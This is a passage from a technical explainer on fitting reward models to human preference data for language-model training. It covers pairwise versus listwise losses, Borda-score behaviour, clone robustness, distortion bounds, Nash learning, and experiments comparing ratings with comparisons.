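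More comparisons between the two joking answers cannot correct the mistake, because both contain a joke. The theorem states that the greedy policy's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for any number of comparisons above one, although the printed proof addresses the case of more than 500. The accompanying simulation used 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the fitted reward became steadily more accurate in the directions the data covered, but the greedy policy remained poor.

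As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which means that the developer uses the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data instead of the best estimate. The plausible range for jokes is wide, so the two joking answers get low pessimistic scores. The range for examples is narrow, so the example-only answer scores highest, even though no annotator compared it with anything. The method needs good data about the features of the best answer, which the many comparisons of the joking answers provide in the counterexample.

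A plausible range is easy to calculate for a linear reward but difficult for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty serves as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near the kinds of answers that the comparisons cover. Their theorem covers only a greedy policy, which takes the maximum, and they list the full procedure, with a pretrained policy and a penalty, as an open problem. The counterexample proves that a greedy policy can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often real training does.

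### Which pairs a developer can leave out

Training only on neighboring pairs (A over B, B over C and C over D) biases the rewards, even with unlimited data, although these pairs determine the whole order.

If answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and annotators follow Plackett-Luce, A beats B in 73% of full rankings, as Bradley-Terry predicts. But C falls between A and B more often when A wins than when B does, so A beats B in only 70% of the rankings where the two are neighbors. Similar selection affects the other pairs. Fitting rewards to neighboring pairs alone therefore gives gaps of about 0.76 between A and B and 0.84 between B and C, when both should be 1.

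Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, worked out which selections of pairs give consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true rewards as the data grow. Khetan and Oh had already given sufficient conditions for the Plackett-Luce model. Zhao and Xia gave necessary and sufficient conditions, and extended them to other ranking models.

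Their rule for Plackett-Luce follows the series of choices. If a developer pairs the first-ranked answer with any later one, they must pair it with every later answer and give all those pairs equal weight. The same applies to each later answer and those ranked below it. The weight may differ from position to position and may be zero.

Using all K(K−1)/2 pairs satisfies the rule, and so does using only the pairs that match the top answer with each of the others. Those pairs are the ones available when annotators pick one favorite out of four, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues. Using only pairs of answers next to each other in the ranking breaks the rule for any list longer than two.

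Which pairs to use also depends on the noise in people's judgments. In Plackett-Luce, Thurstone's fluctuating impressions follow a lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. For Thurstone-style models with a symmetric bell curve, Zhao and Xia recommend using every pair with equal weight. OpenAI's choice to use all the pairs therefore suits either kind of noise, though a symmetric bell curve would require a slightly different formula from Bradley-Terry.

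Statisticians originally broke rankings into pairs largely to save computation, because the probability of a whole ranking has no simple formula for most noise distributions. Plackett-Luce is the known exception. Pairs save little computation when a large neural network scores at most nine answers, since either loss needs K scores from the network. A better practical reason to use pairs is that they are easy to drop. When a contractor tied two answers, OpenAI could leave out that pair, whereas the Plackett-Luce formula needs an extension to handle ties.

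### The scores still have no zero point

Listwise fitting determines only the differences between rewards, even though it compares each answer with the whole list instead of one other answer. Adding 10 to all four rewards multiplies every numerator and every denominator in the Plackett-Luce formula by exp(10), and the factors cancel. Rewards of 12, 11, 10 and 9 therefore give the ranking A, B, C, D the same probability, 0.313, as rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With K answers, the data can determine at most K − 1 gaps between rewards.

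Infinitely many solutions are equally good, so the theoretical papers have to pick one by convention before they can prove anything. Zhao and Xia set the last item's average to zero, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights θ to sum to zero.

As with pairs, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores on different prompts are still related because the same weights produce them all, but that relation comes from how the network generalizes and from its initial weights.

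Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which one best-of-n picks. It also doesn't change the probabilities in the exact solution for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because it multiplies exp(score/β) by the same factor for every answer. The missing zero point does matter if a developer wants to reject every answer below a fixed score, or to keep only the prompts on which a model does well, since a ranking doesn't show whether even the best answer is good.

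### A ranking records no margins

A ranking of any length also leaves out how much better one answer is than the next. Rank breaking doesn't recover this information, because it gives A over D the same label as A over B, even though two answers lie between A and D.

The gaps between a fitted reward model's scores come from how often each preference recurs, across annotators or across similar answers to different prompts. These gaps measure differences in quality only if people choose more consistently when the difference is larger.

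A single ranking can't determine the gaps between scores. Doubling the scores in the worked example to 4, 2, 0 and −2 cuts the Plackett-Luce loss from 1.16 to 0.41 and the sum of the pairwise losses from 1.24 to 0.42. Doubling them again would reduce both further, although the annotator has provided no new information. Developers who want margins have to ask annotators for them, as Meta did for Llama 2.

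### When the two methods disagree

All the guarantees for the two methods assume that annotators choose as the Plackett-Luce model describes. Under this model, the relative chances of choosing B and C don't depend on what else is in the list, and every annotator uses the same rewards. If either assumption fails, the two methods may still give different reward estimates however much data is collected.

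Zhao and Xia use an example with two opposite rankings of three items, as when one annotator ranks three bread answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. In every pair, each answer wins once, so rank breaking with equal weights gives all three the same score. Zhao and Xia instead give a weight of 1/3 to the pairs that involve the top answer and 1/2 to the remaining pair. With these weights, which their rule permits, B scores 0.41 higher than A and C. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood puts B 0.35 higher.

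B gains under Plackett-Luce because winning the second choice, with only one rival left, is stronger evidence than losing the first. Two of the three answers must lose the first choice, so losing it is weak evidence against B. Rank breaking with equal weights instead counts B's loss to the top answer and its win over the bottom one as equal and opposite.

Collecting more rankings would not resolve this. If half of a large group of annotators ranked the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the fitted scores would be the same as with two annotators, one for each ranking. Training a policy on the Plackett-Luce scores would push it toward B, which nobody ranked first, while training it on scores fitted to equally weighted pairs would not push it toward any of the three.

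## What the fitted reward represents when annotators want different things

With enough data and a separate reward for every answer, the Bradley-Terry fit orders answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen answer. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose 18th-century voting rule uses the same idea. The three-way tie that pairwise fitting produces from two opposite rankings is an example of this ordering.

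### Why the fit follows the Borda score

We assume that annotators have compared every pair of answers to one prompt equally often, and enough times that the observed share who prefer A to B equals the true share. We write P(A over B) for this share and σ(t) for 1/[1 + exp(−t)], the Bradley-Terry probability that an answer is preferred to another when its reward exceeds the other's by t.

In training, every annotator who prefers A to B pushes A's reward up with strength 1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)). Every annotator who prefers B pushes it down with strength σ(r(A) − r(B)). Averaged over annotators, the net push on A from this pair is

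P(A over B) − σ(r(A) − r(B))

or the actual share minus the predicted share. A's reward settles when the pushes from all its rivals add up to zero. At that point,

average of P(A over B) over all rivals B = average of σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all rivals B

The left side is A's Borda score. The fitted model's average prediction for each answer is therefore right, even though the model can be wrong about every pair.

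We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(B)) over all K answers B in the set. For any answer A, f(r(A)) equals K − 1 times A's Borda score, plus σ(0) = 1/2 from the term where B is A. If A has a higher Borda score than C, then f(r(A)) is larger than f(r(C)). Since f increases with t, r(A) must be larger than r(C). By the same argument in reverse, a higher reward means a higher Borda score.

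A developer may draw some answers more often than others. The result still holds if the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently, but each competing answer then counts in proportion to how often it appears.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces one part of this proof, the equality of average win rates, to Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of strengths had produced the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009.

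*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the theorem for reward models and applies it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and, if a developer pools comparisons made for helpfulness with those made for harmlessness, the instruction the annotator was following.

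When all annotators share the same rewards and differ only through Bradley-Terry noise, the Borda order is the same as the order of those rewards, so the theorem matters only when annotators want different things. In the exact solution for the policy with a KL penalty, the answer with the highest Borda score then grows in probability by the largest factor, although an answer that was much more common at the start may still be more common afterwards.

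### A worse answer can change the winner

Suppose 51% of annotators like short explanations of why bread dough rises, and 49% like long ones. Answer X is short, Y is long, and Z is a copy of Y with several misspellings. The annotators who like short answers rank the three X, Y, Z, and the others rank them Y, Z, X.

If annotators see only X and Y, X wins 51% of comparisons and gets a reward 0.04 higher than Y's. Adding Z gives the following results.

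| Answer | Preferred to X by | Preferred to Y by | Preferred to Z by | Borda score | Fitted reward (X set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Y | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| Z | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

Y now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Y gains because every annotator prefers it to Z, while only 51% prefer X to Z. The fitted rewards imply that 67% of annotators prefer Y to X, when only 49% do, and that 82% prefer Y to Z, when all of them do. The two errors cancel, so Y's average predicted win rate is 0.745, as the theorem requires.

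Z can have this effect even when it is rare. If the developer draws the answers for each comparison independently from a pool, Y overtakes X once Z makes up more than 2% of the pool.

If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, X ranks first again. The data then record X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z as if each preference were unanimous. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. X beats two rivals, Y beats one and Z beats none. All-or-nothing labels would drive the reward gaps to infinity, so the developer must also penalize large rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects take such a vote and discard the size of the majority as noise. OpenAI instead left conflicting choices in InstructGPT's training set.

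The annotators and their preferences are the same in all three cases, but training favors X, then Y, then X again. The candidate set and the preprocessing are therefore part of the objective. When Stiennon and colleagues mixed answers from whichever sources seemed most useful at the time, they also influenced which answers would get high rewards.

Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If everyone who likes short answers claimed to prefer the misspelled Z to Y, the Borda scores would be 0.51 for X, 0.50 for Z and 0.49 for Y, and X would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. This theoretical result is not evidence that annotators have done so.

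### Broad acceptability or majority support

Whether Y or X should win is a question of values. One argument for Y is that every annotator ranks it first or second, while 49% rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring breadth of acceptability, because it gives higher scores to answers that do fairly well with everyone and lower scores to answers that divide people. Critics usually object that it can favor bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A policy trained on such scores would learn to avoid the distinctive answers.

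Another argument for Borda is that positions in a ranking may indicate how strongly people feel. People who like long answers would rather read a misspelled long answer than a clean short one, so they seem to care a lot about length. But this evidence depends on which answers are in the list. Suppose Z had been a misspelled copy of X instead of Y. The people who like short answers would then rank X, Z, Y, and those who like long answers would rank Y, X, Z. X would win easily, with 0.755 to Y's 0.49, even though nobody's feelings about length had changed.

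A developer who cares about majority support can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairwise preferences. This is most useful when majorities form a cycle, since no set of rewards can represent one. In the earlier example of seven volunteers, five preferred A to B, five preferred B to C, and four preferred C to A. Their Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.43 for C, so a reward model would put A above C even though four of the seven preferred C.

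Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers its answer to the other's. Training aims for the game's equilibrium, a policy for which no other policy's answers are preferred to its own more than half the time. In practice, the policy learns by playing against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers and no KL penalty, the equilibrium is the result of a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns a probability to each answer instead of choosing a single winner.

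For the seven volunteers, the equilibrium policy answers A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. Against a rival that always answers A, it gives B one time in seven and usually loses, and gives C three times in seven and narrowly wins. The rest of the time it also answers A and ties. Overall, it wins exactly as often as it loses, and the same is true against a rival that always answers B or always answers C. The variation in its answers reflects the volunteers' unresolved disagreement.

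When one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the example of short and long explanations, it would always give X, even to the 49% who rank it last, whether or not Z is in the set. If the people who like short answers care little about length and the others care a lot, Borda's choice of Y is better for annotators on average. Nash learning and reward modeling therefore make different compromises between annotators.

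### Near-duplicate answers

Voting theorists call candidates clones when every voter ranks them next to each other, as every annotator does with Y and the misspelled copy Z. Tideman, whose ranked-pairs rule OpenAssistant adapted, introduced the requirement that adding a clone should not change the result of an election, and Borda's rule violates it.

Two samples from the same language model often give the same explanation in different words, and such near-duplicates can change which answer has the highest Borda score. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 70% prefer B to C. The Borda scores are then 0.575 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.375 for C. If we add a paraphrase of C that does exactly as well as C against A and B, A's score falls to 0.567 and B's rises to 0.60, which puts B first. B gains because it beats C more often than A does, and C now counts twice. If one set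 of Bradley-Terry rewards fitted all three percentages, the paraphrase would not have changed the order.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the requirement to reward models. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes every existing reward by as little as desired, and the two answers get nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

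Their remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. It represents each answer as a point in space, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An answer's weight is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. The remedy then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both answers. In one of their illustrations, three answers lie at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer right beside the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth answers share the remaining 0.42. In the example with A, B and C, splitting C's weight between C and its paraphrase would put A ahead again.

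The proof that this works assumes that the data give the true preference shares for every pair, and that no annotator's reward changes abruptly between nearby answers. The second assumption can fail for text, because adding "not" barely changes an answer's wording but can make it false. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the embedding places such answers far apart. A developer also has to decide what counts as the whole space of answers.

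Procaccia and colleagues compared the standard loss with the weighted loss on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who gave different importance to food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward until near-duplicates were added to the training data, after which art did. With the weighted loss, adding them hardly changed the average rewards for the three topics. The experiment used neural networks and real text, but a language model stood in for the annotators, and the researchers designed the data to contain near-duplicates. They say the experiment doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

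### One network for every answer

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer has its own reward and that the preference shares are known. But in real data, most answers appear in only one candidate set, and often only one annotator ranks that set. The network has to fill in the missing comparisons by generalizing from similar answers and prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover. A trained reward model may therefore depart from the Borda order in ways that nobody can predict from the formula.

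The fitted reward can violate unanimity, the requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. It always satisfies unanimity when each answer has a separate reward. If everyone prefers A to B, and each person's preferences are consistent, then A does at least as well as B against every other answer and also beats B directly, so A has the higher Borda score.

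This guarantee can fail when the model is restricted. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a reward model can use only the length of an answer. Annotators compare a correct answer of 50 words, a copy with a 10-word false statement added, and a thorough answer of 300 words. Everyone prefers the 50-word answer to the 60-word one, but 70% prefer the 300-word answer to either. The best fit gives about 0.003 points per word, because the two comparisons with the long answer involve large differences in length and dominate the loss. The 60-word answer therefore gets a slightly higher reward than the 50-word answer, although everyone prefers the shorter one.

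In this example, letting the model detect the false statement would solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues that rules out a general solution through a better loss function when rewards are linear, as in Zhu and colleagues' theory. For any loss in a broad family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, there are answers, features and annotators for which the fitted reward scores one answer above another that every annotator prefers. This is true even when the developer knows how every annotator would judge every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of reward function.

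These existence proofs show that a network approximating a voting rule can lack a property the rule has, but they don't show how often a large network reverses unanimous preferences. Testing a particular reward model on pairs where annotators agree would give more direct evidence.

### Votes do not measure what is at stake

Many people would judge a policy by the average benefit, or utility, it brings to its users. Pairwise choices can favor a policy with lower average utility because they count people who care a little almost as heavily as people who care a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but deprives poorer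 students of information they need to pay for college.

More data of the same kind can't reveal the annotators' average reward. Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with personal rewards. In one population, everyone gives A and B the same reward, so 50% of choices favor A. In another, 10% of people give A a reward 6 points higher than B and choose it 99.8% of the time, while the other 90% give B a reward 0.22 points higher and choose A 44.5% of the time. This second population also chooses A in 50% of comparisons, but its average reward for A is 0.4 points higher than for B. The percentages match because the probability of choosing A levels off as its reward advantage grows. Someone with a gap of 3 points chooses A 95% of the time, and doubling the gap adds less than 5 percentage points. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two types of annotator and two answers,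 the error in estimating the average reward can be arbitrarily large.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the highest achievable average utility. They give every annotator a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η × (utility of y − utility of z)). A larger η means that people choose more consistently. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average, while a distortion of 5 means that it may achieve only a fifth of it.

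Without a KL penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove the bounds below for this case, assuming unlimited data.

| η | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper bound for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

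The third column comes from the formula (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η))/(1 − exp(−η)), and the last column is its square. The limit on every method assumes one comparison per annotator and a large candidate set. The upper bound for Borda assumes the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. For large η, Gölz and colleagues also found populations where Borda's distortion is about η, twice the unavoidable amount. Nash learning's distortion equals the unavoidable amount.

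The proof of the unavoidable loss uses a small group of annotators who strongly prefer one answer. In an example with η = 5, 1% of annotators get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer. The other 99% get 0 from a and about 0.004 from each of the others. The annotators' choices between any two answers then split 50–50, so no method can tell which answer is a, even though a has an average utility of 0.010 and the others have 0.004 each.

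A KL limit can make RLHF do much worse. Suppose annotators mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the starting policy almost never gives. The fitted rewards for a and b then depend mostly on how each performs against c. The reward for b can be higher because a tiny minority strongly prefers b to c, even if a has a far higher average utility. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving c often, so it moves to b. In such examples, the distortion grows exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded if the answers in each pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its bound on distortion in all these settings.

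The exponential result depends on annotators judging a very different mix of answers from the one the starting policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two mixes are the same. Their figures describe the worst population for each η, so they don't predict how much utility a typical reward model loses. Nash learning has a better bound, but it doesn't do better on every population, as the example of short and long explanations shows.

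### What three-way choices reveal

Fitting a reward model to pooled pairs also loses the connections between people's tastes. Under the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a standard counterexample, which the economist Gérard Debreu introduced in 1960, half of all travelers prefer red buses to blue ones. Two companies, A and B, run red buses, and travelers are evenly divided between them.

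Each of the three buses wins half of its paired comparisons, so the fitted model gives them equal rewards and predicts that a third of travelers will take each one when all three are available. But half of the travelers prefer blue with or without the second red bus, so the real shares are one half for the blue bus and one quarter for each red bus. The model goes wrong because a traveler who likes one red bus is very likely to like the other.

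Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, studied a model that allows for such connections. Each person's utilities for all the options come from a joint bell-curve distribution, whose correlations describe how closely tastes for two options go together. They prove that with three or more options, no number of paired comparisons can determine the correlations. In the bus example, for instance, every pair splits 50–50 when all the average utilities are equal, whether the correlations are strong or absent.

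Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, under their model, choices of the best of three do determine all the average utilities and correlations, apart from a shift and a change of scale that never affect anyone's choice. For example, if tastes for the three buses are unrelated, each bus gets a third of the choices, and the blue bus's share rises toward one half as tastes for the two red buses become more correlated. With the correlations, a developer can use a person's past choices to predict which new answers that person will like, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better personalized predictions on several real datasets.

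This finding matters for rankings because any ranking of three or more answers already contains best-of-three choices. Rank breaking pools everyone's pairs, which discards the information that people who ranked one long answer highly also tended to like the other. A developer who collected long lists to save reading time may already have data about different groups of annotators, but the usual loss doesn't use it. The Plackett-Luce loss uses whole rankings but doesn't recover these correlations either, because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

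### Asking the same person again

Suppose a group of annotators splits 50–50 between two answers. Each person may be choosing at random because the question is hard, half may firmly want one answer and half the other, or everyone may think the answers equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Repeated questions to one person provide a different kind of information.

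| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers equally good | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer can identify firm disagreement by asking people the same question twice and hidden ties by letting them abstain, and needs both methods to separate all three cases. Random choices require more judgments to average out the noise, while firm disagreement is a reason to consider giving different users different answers. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the same assumptions as their proofs. One assumption is that a person's two answers are linked only by that person's lasting preferences, which fails if people remember their first answer.

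Repeats can also show how strongly each annotator prefers one answer. In the example where 10% of annotators strongly prefer A and 90% slightly prefer B, asking each person many times would show that the 10% choose A almost always and the 90% choose it 44% of the time. The developer could convert each person's percentage into a reward gap and average the gaps, which a single pooled percentage doesn't allow.

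Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times comparisons must be repeated to rank language models by average utility across users and tasks. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two models' averages. A simple method estimates each user's reward gap on each task, limits it to the possible range, and averages the estimates. Limiting the estimates biases them, so the number of repeats needed can grow in proportion to 1/Δ². With better corrections for bias, it grows only with log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. Halving Δ then adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling the number.

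Public comparison sites would have to change a lot to collect even a few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user, spread across different prompts. One of their methods randomly varies how often it repeats a question and needs only a constant number of repeats on average, but it still has to ask some users many times.

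Other objectives may need fewer questions per person. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about fairness may prefer the first. One comparison per annotator can't show whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under additional assumptions about how people's rewards depend on known features of the answers, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, as long as the developer records which two came from the same person.

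## Experiments comparing rankings, pairs and ratings

Replacing ratings with comparisons usually changes the annotators' task, the time it takes and the reward model's loss all at once. An experiment can isolate one of these changes only if it keeps the prompts, the answers and the network the same. Few experiments do all of this, and most of those that come close compare ratings with pairs rather than pairs with long rankings.

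### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 prompts. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared the answers in pairs and could call a tie. The paper calls these comparisons rankings, although each covers only two answers. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that the higher-rated answer wins and equal ratings make a tie.

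The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct choice in 59.4% of 500 human comparisons. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs in the same two ways, and its ratings conflicted with its direct choices on 58% of them. (These figures follow the paper's tables; its introduction swaps them.)

| Ratings and direct comparison | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 42% |
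| A tie in one, a preference in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 9% |

Most of the conflicts between ratings and direct comparisons involved a tie. Two answers often received the same rating on the seven-point scale, but when human ratings were tied, people comparing the answers directly still chose a winner two thirds of the time. Reversals were less common. When people expressed a preference in both formats, the second preference reversed the first about one time in three.

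These figures mix the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority of three other people's, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree about 63% of the time. Switching from ratings to comparisons may therefore have caused little more conflict than switching annotators does. Separating the two effects would require the same people to judge the same answers twice in the same format.

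Some evidence suggests that the format matters too. The conflicting pairs were closer in quality than the others, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators decide between such close answers by whichever aspect they happen to focus on. In one example, the people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. The people who rated the answers marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

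Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement between ratings and comparisons. This Nvidia dataset adds comparisons to an earlier set of ratings, on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated both answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The final preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

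The procedure probably accounts for much of this. Annotators gave their ratings just before choosing, so they could keep the two consistent. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments, which removes much of the noise from individual annotators. Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the averaged comparison favored one of them in 45.5% of cases. Like the human data from Bansal and colleagues, this suggests that comparisons can show differences too small to register on a short rating scale.

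### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues had too few human judgments to train on, so they trained their reward models only on judgments from GPT-3.5. They trained one model to predict the ratings and the other on the comparisons, excluding ties, with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then used each model to select the highest-scoring of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

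When people compared the answers directly, random Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, answers chosen by the ratings model won 39.2%, and answers chosen by the comparison model won 45.1%. When people rated the answers one at a time, the ratings model beat plain Alpaca by 5 points and the comparison model beat it by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favors the reward model trained on the same format. They saw the same pattern when they converted the ratings into preferences before training, so the difference in loss functions doesn't fully explain it.

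The comparison model led by 5.9 points in one evaluation but trailed by only 0.7 in the ratings-based one. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the ratings-based evaluation is better read as showing no clear difference between the two models than as a reversal.

Collecting the comparisons cost $600 and the ratings cost $150, because five answers make ten pairs and the researchers queried GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, which left roughly 25,000 for training, about as many as the 24,600 ratings. With $600, the researchers could have rated answers to four times as many prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show which format is better for a developer on a fixed budget.

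Wang and colleagues trained much larger reward models on human judgments, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of prompts on which it gives the better answer a higher reward, averaged over four categories.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
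|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by stated strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information the annotators gave. Ratings and strength-weighted comparisons differ by 0.3 points, which is too little to interpret. When the researchers retrained their 93.7-point model without 42 training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, its score changed by 0.4 points.

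Adding real comparisons to a model trained on ratings raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7, while adding pairs made from the ratings left it at 92.9. The comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained policies directly on the pairs, without a reward model. They scored the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate was 40.4% for the policy trained on real comparisons and 32.6% for the one trained on converted ratings. A developer who already has ratings therefore can't assume that calculating the difference between two of them is as good as asking for a comparison.

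Several other differences could have affected these results. Annotators always rated before they compared, so the comparisons may have benefited from the closer reading. The ratings models trained on their data twice and the comparison models once, because comparison models overfit on a second pass. For each setup, Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the saved version with the highest RewardBench score, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They also dropped pairs whose annotators disagreed widely or whose average preference rounded to zero. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the score by 1.0 points, and also using all the annotators' judgments instead of the three most similar lowered it by another 0.4. Cleaning the labels made more difference than choosing between ratings and weighted comparisons.

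The formats also produce scores with different uses. A ratings model predicts a number between 0 and 4 with a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every answer below 2. The scores from the best comparison-based model in the study ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair.

### Recording how strong a preference is

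When annotators say how much better an answer is, the developer has to decide how the loss should use that information. Suppose the strength m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, and the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Wang and colleagues compared three losses:

plain: −log σ(gap)

margin: −log σ(gap − m)

scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the data. For a pair in which annotators called one answer much better (m = 3), the three losses are as follows.

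| Model's gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is high even when the model has the order right with a gap of 1. The scaled loss is fairly low in that case and is highest when the model gets a strong preference badly wrong. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss can push the model away from predictions that are already correct. They also expect the scaled loss to handle mistaken labels better, since annotators are more likely to err on slight preferences. They didn't test either explanation separately.

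The margin loss also fixes a unit for the scores by treating "much better" as a gap of 3 in log-odds. Nothing in the annotators' instructions guarantees that gap, and the loss assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by the phrase. The scaled loss makes only the weaker assumption that stronger preferences should get more weight.

### Ranking the comparisons instead of the answers

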